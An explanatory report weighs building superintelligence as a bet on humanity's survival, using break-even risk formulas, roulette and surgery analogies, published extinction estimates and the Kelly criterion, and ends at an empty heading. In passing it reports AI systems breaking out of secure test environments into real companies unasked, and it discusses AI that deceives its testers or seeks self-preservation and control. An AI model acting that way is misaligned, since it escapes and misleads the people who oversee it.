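# Building superintelligence as a bet on humanity's survival

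## What does it mean to call building superintelligence a bet?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Supporters hope it will cure diseases, reverse ageing and make the world much richer, while critics fear it will escape human control and kill everyone. Building superintelligence is a bet because the builders must commit to it before anyone knows which of these will happen.

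Building superintelligence is an odd bet, because the stake is whatever future humanity would otherwise have had, and most of the people who would lose that future take no part in the decision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards such systems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and he finds that risks far above 10% can be worth taking for the people alive today. The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous the technology is, but much of their disagreement is about how good the future would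 be with or without superintelligence.

### The terms of the bet

Extinction here means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives an example of a catastrophe without extinction, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Humanity survives, but most future people live very bad lives.

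The catastrophe probability, or p, is the chance that building superintelligence leads to a specified catastrophe. People often call it "p(doom)" without saying which doom they mean. In Bostrom's 2026 paper it is extinction, and he points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everyone. A person could therefore consistently put the chance of losing control at 50% and the chance of extinction at 20%. The period matters too, since a 1% annual risk comes to about one in three over forty years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns for this reason that a single extinction figure can look precise while hiding large differences between assessments.

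Nobody can estimate the probability p from past launches, because there have been none. It is a degree of belief, and it reflects the available evidence as much as the machine itself. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe, in the sense that matters for decisions, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. This is the standard way to rank risky choices, though not the only one, and using it requires deciding whose good counts as value. On a person-affecting view, as this report uses the term, only the interests of people already alive count in the decision, while on an impersonal view the lives of possible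 future people count as well.

Comparing two risks shows how much this can matter. In one, 10% of the population is certain to die, and in the other, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. The economist Charles Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the two are alike for each living person, because both mean a 10% chance of death. He adds that many people feel the two should not be treated alike. The impersonal view gives one reason to treat them differently, which is that there can still be future generations after the first disaster but not after extinction.

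### Three values and a break-even risk

Suppose that a single decision maker can either build superintelligence now or never build it, and that a launch has only two possible results, success and extinction. Three values then describe the whole problem:

- V₁ is the value of the future if someone builds superintelligence and it goes well.
- V₀ is the value of the future if nobody builds it.
- Extinction has the value zero.

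V₀ is the expected value over everything that might happen in a world without superintelligence. That world is not safe, because people still die of disease and old age, and humanity still faces other dangers, such as nuclear war.

Building brings V₁ with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V₁. Not building has the value V₀. Building therefore comes out ahead when

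(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀.

Divide both sides by V₁, which is positive, and rearrange:

p < 1 − V₀/V₁.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value. If success would be no better than the status quo, the break-even risk is zero or less, so building isn't worth any risk of catastrophe.

Setting extinction at zero only fixes the point from which we measure value, and anyone who loses the bet still loses all of V₀. Jones likewise sets an individual's death at zero and calls this a free normalization. If the catastrophe is something other than extinction, its value, X, replaces the zero, and the same steps give a break-even risk of (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − X). A permanent tyranny so miserable that its subjects would be better off not existing has a negative X, which lowers the risk worth taking. With V₀ at 1 and V₁ at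 35, for instance, the break-even risk is about 97% if the catastrophe is extinction and about 49% if it is as bad as success is good, with X at −35.

The values of 1 and 35 come from Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies for people now alive, which are 1,400 years with superintelligence and 40 years without it. V₀/V₁ is then 1/35, or just under 3%, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1/35, or just over 97%.

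Suppose instead that the status quo holds 99.9% of the value of success, perhaps because humanity could have nearly all of a very long future without superintelligence. Then V₀/V₁ is 0.999, and the break-even risk is 0.1%.

Two people can agree that the chance of extinction is 10% and still disagree about whether to build. One holds the first pair of values, so she calculates that building is worth 0.9 × 35, or 31.5, against 1 for abstaining. The other holds the second pair and counts success as 1, so he gets 0.9 for building against 0.999 for abstaining. Each thinks the answer is obvious. Better evidence about the danger would not bring them to agree unless it changed p drastically, because they disagree about the values of V₀ and V₁.

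| Value of success, as a multiple of the status quo | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.1% |
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 35 | 97% |
| 350 | 99.7% |

In the table, the break-even risk rises quickly at first and then levels off. Raising the value of success from 1.001 to 2 times the status quo raises the break-even risk from one in a thousand to one in two. Once success is worth 35 times the status quo, making it another ten times better adds less than three percentage points. Extravagant claims about how wonderful superintelligence would be therefore matter less than they seem to. It matters more whether the future without it is worth a small fraction of the future with it, or nearly all of it.

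The main published models share this skeleton. Jones gives the cutoff for a one-time extinction risk as one minus the ratio of social welfare without the AI to social welfare with it, which is the same formula in other letters. Bostrom's general version looks different:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each period. A person with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live about 1/m more years, which are worth q/m in total. Replacing V₀ with q₀/m₀ and V₁ with q₁/m₁ in the condition derived above gives his condition.

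The model in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) falls between the two extremes. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

By the same formula, someone who refuses a 10% risk of extinction purely on expected value must think the alternative to building now is worth more than 90% as much as success. Scher and colleagues refuse that risk, though they do not argue from expected value alone. They point out that society already takes strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

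A life 35 times as long may not be 35 times as valuable to the person living it, and if it is worth less than that, the break-even risk is lower. The break-even risk is also only the point at which building and abstaining are equally good on average. In the first case, building at a 96% risk is slightly better than abstaining on average, but it still almost certainly kills everyone. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

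### What the formula leaves out

The calculation uses a single number for the risk, although nobody knows what that number is. This works for one irrevocable choice with no chance to learn more, because a person who thinks a 10% risk and a 50% risk equally likely can use the average, 30%. It goes wrong when tests or further research could tell the two apart before the launch. Bostrom argues that developers should then look for a policy rather than a date. Under such a policy, they launch if the evidence is good enough and keep working if it is not.

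The formula also has only one decision maker, while in reality several companies and states are involved. A company that decides not to build cannot guarantee V₀, because a rival may build anyway, so abstaining is also a gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, each with its own level of risk at which it would rather pause, and that level depends on whether the other state keeps racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies conditions in which the leading developer deploys even though it expects a loss from doing so, because it cares more about stopping its rival from winning.

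V₀ and V₁ also leave out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, because both are totals or averages over many people. Someone who is old and ill has less to lose from an early launch than someone who is young and well, so a gamble that raises the average can still be bad for many of the people exposed to it. The Future of Life Institute's statement treats agreement separately from safety. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

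The largest omission is timing, because the choice is about when to build superintelligence as well as whether to build it. "Never build" and "build later" are different alternatives to "build now", so showing that building now is better than one does not show that it is better than the other.

Suppose the status quo is worth 1, success is worth 35, and launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction. Building now is worth 0.8 × 35, or 28, and never building is worth 1. Suppose also that a delay would cut the risk to 5% but reduce the value of success by a tenth, because some people would die before the benefits arrived. Building later is then worth 0.95 × 31.5, or about 30, so building now is far better than never building but worse than waiting. If the delay cut the risk only to 15%, building later would be worth about 27, and building now would be the better choice. The choice depends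 on how much the delay reduces the risk and how much value is lost by waiting, and the break-even formula includes neither quantity.

The 97% figure comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, but many prominent critics do not ask for a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition includes conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues propose postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. To Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. He treats the choice between now and never as a first step, and most of his paper is about when to build.

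On an impersonal view, the difference in value between never building superintelligence and building it later can be enormous. Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the full powers that technology could give it. If those powers require superintelligence, then never building it would be an existential catastrophe, but building it some decades late would not. In practice, though, a moratorium that everyone intends to be short could become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause might go wrong. Any estimate of the value of delay therefore has to include some chance that superintelligence is never built.

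## Is it like Russian roulette, and what are the odds?

Critics have described building superintelligence as a gamble with everyone's life since at least August 2023, when the magazine Nautilus published *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* by Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) wanted AI companies to prove that their products were safe before releasing them. They thought the danger was greater than in roulette because they believed nobody could control an AI capable of improving its own abilities, as Yampolskiy had already argued in a journal article. They compared anyone hoping to control such a system to an ant trying to decide the outcome of a football game being played around it.

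Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, uses the comparison to criticize governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He believes that each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm", but that investors would fire any who did so alone.

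The gambling charge reached its largest audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In later posts, covered in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that many staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said that staff at Anthropic had, but believed someone less careful would get there first if they stopped. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying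 AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake.

Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, but it was unusual for people still working at the companies to agree in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that Amodei had published a plan the day before to slow AI development without halting it, and concludes that the dispute was never about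 the danger. That seems right for these people, who agree that the danger is real but disagree about what to do.

### Taking the revolver apart

In ordinary Russian roulette, a revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17% of the time. The player knows this because he can count the chambers. Nobody can count the ways superintelligence could go wrong, so a closer comparison would be a revolver loaded by a stranger. Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that the stranger put in three bullets or none. His chance of dying is then 25%, which is worse than in the ordinary game. Not knowing the odds doesn't make the gun safer, but it gives him a reason to check the cylinder. Safety testing is an attempt to do that, although an AI system able to deceive its testers would be harder to inspect than a cylinder.

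The roulette player also has nothing to win. If he survives, he is where he was before, so his break-even risk is zero. With a prize, a one-in-six risk breaks even when surviving and winning is worth 1.2 times as much as not playing, because 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases will think it offers far more than that extra fifth. The comparison is least fair to the builders on this point, though the size of their prize is as much a guess as the risk of catastrophe.

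A Russian roulette player can escape the danger by putting the gun down. Humanity can't escape death quite so easily by not building superintelligence, because about 170,000 people already die every day, as Bostrom points out. If Marks is right about the race, a single company can't escape the danger by stopping either, because a rival may build superintelligence instead.

Russian roulette is also over in an instant, whereas Bostrom concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may have no particular launch moment, only a long series of advances and deployments. This could be worse than a single pull of the trigger. If each new generation of systems carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, twenty generations would together carry a risk of about 33%. Surviving the early generations would be little evidence that later ones are safe, since the early systems might have been too weak to kill everyone.

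A gradual process could also be safer if visible failures come before fatal ones. The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman argued this in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman said that bad things can happen short of extinction, which gives people a chance to stop. Shapira replied that he could not see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button. Recent events partly support both views. Marks mentions that AI systems from several developers recently broke out of secure test environments and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. Coxon himself thinks that such "warning shots" have made agreements between American companies to slow down more likely. Russian roulette gives no such warnings, so on this point the comparison makes the situation look more hopeless than it is.

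But warnings only help if people can still act on them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, doubts that they could after a certain point, though nobody knows which system would bring them to it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that, without more robust alignment, building superintelligence would mean losing control of it permanently, after which "most people could die".

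In ordinary Russian roulette the player points the gun at his own head, but in Russell's version the companies point it at everyone, including themselves. An Anthropic researcher who puts the risk at 10% is accepting a 10% chance of his own death, so it would be odd to accuse him of not caring about the danger. But he also has more to gain than bystanders do. Axios reported that Anthropic's coming stock market launch could value the company at $2 trillion, and a share in that would be valuable even if superintelligence never cured a disease. Builders can therefore rationally accept a higher risk than bystanders would, without being more reckless people. This part of the roulette comparison fits the AI case best, and it leads to the separate question of who may accept a risk for others.

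### The operating table

Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison and instead compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about surgery. The patient has advanced coronary disease and can expect to live several more months. His chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates. Bypass surgery might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds, he will live many more years in better health. Whether and when he should have the operation depends on factors such as his tolerance for risk and the chance that a more skilful surgeon will become available.

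Surgery is a better comparison in some ways, because the patient can gain from accepting the risk and is harmed by declining it. If he would live six months without the operation and ten years if it succeeds, his break-even risk of dying in surgery is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. The roulette player's break-even risk was zero. Anyone who accepts either comparison has therefore assumed a ratio of V₀ to V₁, which decides much of the answer, before looking at any evidence about AI.

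Most people are much less ill than Bostrom's heart patient, who has a few months to live and would probably die before his operation if he postponed it for a year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of everyone alive, so a person picked at random would almost certainly survive the same delay. The comparison therefore exaggerates the danger of waiting for most people, though not for the very old and the gravely ill. The exaggeration is much of what makes the comparison persuasive, but Bostrom's calculations don't depend on it, because they use a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

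In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. But "everyone" means different things in the two sentences. Bostrom means each person now alive, dying one after another while children and grandchildren take their places. A species can survive that. Everyone alive in 1800 is dead, and there are far more people now than there were then. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that all of us die together, with nobody left to come after.

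Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, and on the person-affecting view it doesn't matter to the calculation that others will replace the people now alive, so the surgery comparison holds up fairly well. He also says that humanity faces existential risks from other technologies and that these seem likely to grow. If so, the species may be ill as well as its members, but that claim needs its own evidence. A prognosis for humanity would require the yearly chance of extinction without superintelligence, which tables of individual death rates don't include.

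Surgery is also the only treatment that can save Bostrom's patient, but superintelligence may not be the only way to lengthen lives. Medicine has already lengthened them a good deal without it, and weaker AI systems may help to discover new drugs. The better these alternatives are, the higher V₀ is and the lower the risk worth taking. Bostrom allows for this to some extent in another part of his paper, which covers the case where life expectancy rises without advanced AI.

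The surgeon in Bostrom's comparison is harder to defend. Heart surgeons have performed many bypass operations, and a hospital can tell a patient how many people like him have died, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning one and was not clearly on track to have one. A patient whose surgeon said this would presumably ask whether the operation could wait, and Bostrom's comparison is consistent with waiting.

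The comparison with heart surgery would fit the AI case only if nobody had performed the operation before and the whole population underwent it at once. If it failed, the healthy would die along with the sick, most of them without having chosen the operation, and there would be no next patient. When a heart patient dies during surgery, everyone else goes on living, and other surgeons can learn from what went wrong.

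Axios uses a more familiar example, in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The example shows how far AI falls short of other industries' standards, and it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as Hunt and Yampolskiy wanted. But the passenger already has aircraft that work, so the new one offers him little beyond a better flight, and he can refuse to board. Aviation also became safe partly through accidents, which left people alive to investigate them.

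### The published odds

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thought the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" was more than 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Unlike most such estimates, this one states both an outcome and a period, but news reports still altered it. A summary in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented Hubinger's personal estimate as the company's. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* added a condition that is not in the post, that there is no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. The same article says that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without such steps.

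Other estimates are more extreme in both directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, at effectively zero. The best-known figures for researchers as a group come from a 2023 survey by the organisation AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the exact wording of one of the survey's questions and the results. The table sets these figures beside those Axios collected.

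| Who | Date | Outcome | Period | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | Marcus |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Unclear | 70% | The Free Press Journal |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Not given | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
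| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Not given | "The risk" | None given | Up to 20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | By 2025 | Existential catastrophe | None given | 99% | Field |
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | Existential catastrophe | None given | Effectively zero | Field |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kestin and Soares |

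These figures are probabilities of different events, so they should not be compared on one scale. Amodei's 25% is not an estimate of extinction, and he could stand by it while putting the chance of extinction well below Hubinger's figure. The researchers' answers combine extinction with permanent disempowerment.

Most of the estimates also have no time period. Hubinger gives one, but he can't think the risk is spread evenly over it, since he called the risk from current models "low", according to The Korea Times. Most of his 10% must therefore come from systems that nobody has built yet.

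None of these numbers is quite the p in the break-even formula either, because p is the risk if somebody builds superintelligence, and the decade in Hubinger's estimate might end before anyone does. Suppose he thought there was an even chance of superintelligence within ten years, and that AI could cause extinction only through superintelligence. An overall risk of 10% would then mean a 20% risk if somebody builds it. A published estimate may be low only because its author expects superintelligence to arrive late, so putting it straight into the formula could understate p.

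### What the researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 1,321 of them answered the question in the table. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which happens to be almost exactly the risk in Russian roulette. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Ten people who answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%. The median describes the typical researcher, but the mean is arguably better for making a decision, because a person who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use their average.

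Other wordings of the question gave somewhat different results. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economist Noah Smith summarises the medians as 5–10% and the means as 15–20%. These figures are now out of date, since the researchers answered before the test break-outs of 2026 and before most of the systems that people now worry about.

Several scientists objected to the survey when it appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that for some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions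 about extinction never specified how it would happen. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers see a danger, and that at least one survey should cover this.

The response rate is a more serious problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, and she suspects that the people who replied were more junior or keener to have their voices heard. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the average. Kestin and Soares also mention that people who have chosen a career in AI may be inclined to think it safe.

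The survey is evidence that in 2023 fear of an AI catastrophe was common among people who publish AI research, and not confined to a few campaigners. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger because, as Dietterich said, most respondents had probably not done a careful risk analysis before answering.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI to find out what explains the disagreement. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will come to seek control and self-preservation.

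Safety researchers and academics differed sharply on the statement that we can always just turn our AIs off, giving it average ratings of 1.29 and 2.93 respectively. This disagreement about how AI systems will behave could easily account for a gap between 1% and 50%, because someone who thinks the off switch will always work can rule out nearly every route to extinction.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about the arguments. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with quite different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that the discipline needs to explain its basic concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. The sample is also weak, because only about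 one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, came from a single fellowship programme.

The two camps are less separate than their averages suggest. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve a good deal of work.

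Some sceptics think that extinction is close to impossible. Marcus accepts that AI does real harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he doesn't think they are trying to take over or will be any time soon. Even if they were, he says, someone would have to explain how they could kill every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated answer. This is a good objection to precise extinction figures, but it has less force against the risk of existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

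The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a more basic doubt. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and that even a very clever system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs no deeper philosophy to expect later systems to overtake people. He is probably right that the trend doesn't depend on an exact definition of intelligence. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because if a system needs years of trial and error to learn how to defeat humanity, people have years to notice.

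### Using a number that nobody measured

The revolver's one-in-six risk is a frequency, which anyone could confirm by spinning the cylinder and firing into a sandbag a few thousand times. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident he is. Some degrees of belief are very reliable. We trust a weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain because it has rained on about a tenth of the days when she said so. Nobody has a record like that for predicting human extinction, and a person whose prediction came true would not be alive to start one.

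Betting would not help much either. A person who believes an event has a 10% chance should be willing to pay $1 for a ticket that returns $10 if it happens. But a ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless at any probability, because nobody would be alive to collect, so it is hard to give people a financial reason to state these beliefs carefully.

People also change their estimates easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares helped to write up the study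 of his own event, so the results are no guide to public opinion. People should change their minds when they hear good arguments, but if an hour's event can shift estimates this much, then the decimal in "16.2%" is meaningless, and the answers of the 1,321 researchers are not independent, because they have read the same few arguments.

Insiders may know things the public doesn't, but they may also have financial motives or be mistaken. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of the stock market launch, and Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly helped AI companies raise money. Coxon doesn't fit that theory well, because he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity had vested. That is a reason to think he is sincere, but his estimate could still be wrong. For example, the writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened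 to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

Some critics think people should stop quoting such numbers because there is no method behind them. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the habit to a late-night dormitory conversation in which people assign probabilities without any framework for doing so. That is a fair description of much that people post online, but it doesn't show that the probability is low, or that anyone can decide whether to build superintelligence without assuming one. A company that builds superintelligence acts as though the risk were below the break-even point, and a government that bans it acts as though the risk were above that point, even if neither writes down a figure.

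They need to know which side of the break-even point the risk falls on, and a rough number is often enough for that. If we generously treat every figure in the table as an estimate of p, a person whose break-even risk is 97% would prefer building now to never building on every estimate except Yampolskiy's, while a person whose break-even risk is 0.1% would refuse on every estimate except LeCun's. Whether Hubinger or the median researcher of 2023 was closer to the truth would matter a great deal only to someone whose break-even risk lay between their two answers, at about 5 to 10%.

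## How should one reckon when a loss can never be recovered?

The break-even formula treats extinction like any other bad result, which is correct for a single bet that someone must take now or never. But decisions usually come in sequences. People can often wait and decide later, when they know more, and those who gamble and survive often face another gamble. Extinction ends the sequence, so the value of a risky choice depends partly on how many more such choices will follow and on what people could learn by waiting.

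### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian, felt very strongly that utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning they should rank gambles by expected value alone. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

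Bankman-Fried did not refuse to play, but he wanted to assume that the two Earths could not affect each other, since humanity might have settled the second one anyway. Cowen suggested that playing would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that playing might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

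| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

The expected value rises by 2% with every round, but after ten rounds all of it comes from a one-in-840 chance of owning 1,024 Earths. There is also no best time to stop, because playing another round always raises the expected value. Someone who maximises expected value one round at a time therefore never stops, and is certain to lose everything.

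This is a problem with playing forever, and it doesn't show that playing once would be a mistake. A person who refuses even the first round needs another reason, for example that a second Earth would be worth less than the first. Judge Lewis Kaplan didn't make this distinction when he sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reports that Kaplan described him as willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth.

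AI development could resemble Cowen's game if each generation of systems brings its own risk. If each of five generations carries a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If each success also makes the world 1.2 times as valuable, each release looks worthwhile by itself, because it multiplies expected value by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. A regulator who judged the releases one at a time on this basis would approve all five without ever considering the combined 41% risk of extinction.

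The 59% assumes that the risks are independent. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether today's training methods produce dangerous goals, then either every generation is fatal or none is, and the total risk stays at 10% however many generations there are. Even if the risks are independent, repetition makes ruin certain only when they don't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each generation, humanity would have an 81% chance of surviving an endless series of generations.

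What counts as a round also matters. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which comes with each advance. At a hazard rate of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Slower development means more months of operating risk for the same number of advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that only the advances are dangerous. In their model, firms that stop advancing keep the profits from the technology they already have and face no further risk, while disaster is certain if nobody ever stops. On that assumption, humanity can choose how many rounds to play and keep what it has gained when it stops.

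### Betting less than everything

Gamblers usually avoid the danger of double or nothing by staking only part of their money. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). For an even-money bet that wins with probability w, a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes a fraction 2w − 1 of it each time. If w is 51%, that fraction is 2%, and he can expect long-run growth of about 0.02% a round, which doubles his money in roughly 3,500 rounds. If he stakes 4%, he gets almost no growth. If he stakes everything, he loses all his money the first time he loses a bet.

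Kelly's rule is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule forbids any bet that could lose everything, however good the odds.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971) that Kelly's rule is not the best choice for everyone just because it is almost sure to come out ahead in the long run. Over any fixed number of rounds, a person who cares only about average wealth does better by staking more than Kelly recommends, and a very cautious person does better by staking less. Kelly's fraction suits people for whom extra money loses value at one particular rate as they get richer.

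Samuelson seems right that Kelly's rule is not a general standard of rational choice, and it applies especially badly to a single launch of superintelligence. Kelly's argument depends on many rounds of betting and a stake that the gambler can divide, but humanity can't bet 2% of its survival and keep the other 98%. A 2% risk of extinction is a small chance of losing everything, which the rule forbids, so anyone who applied it literally would be treating extinction as infinitely bad. A more modest version of the rule still applies. Developers should limit a failure to one company or one industry where they can before risking anything larger, because the survivors of a limited failure can try again.

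### What it is worth to keep the choice open

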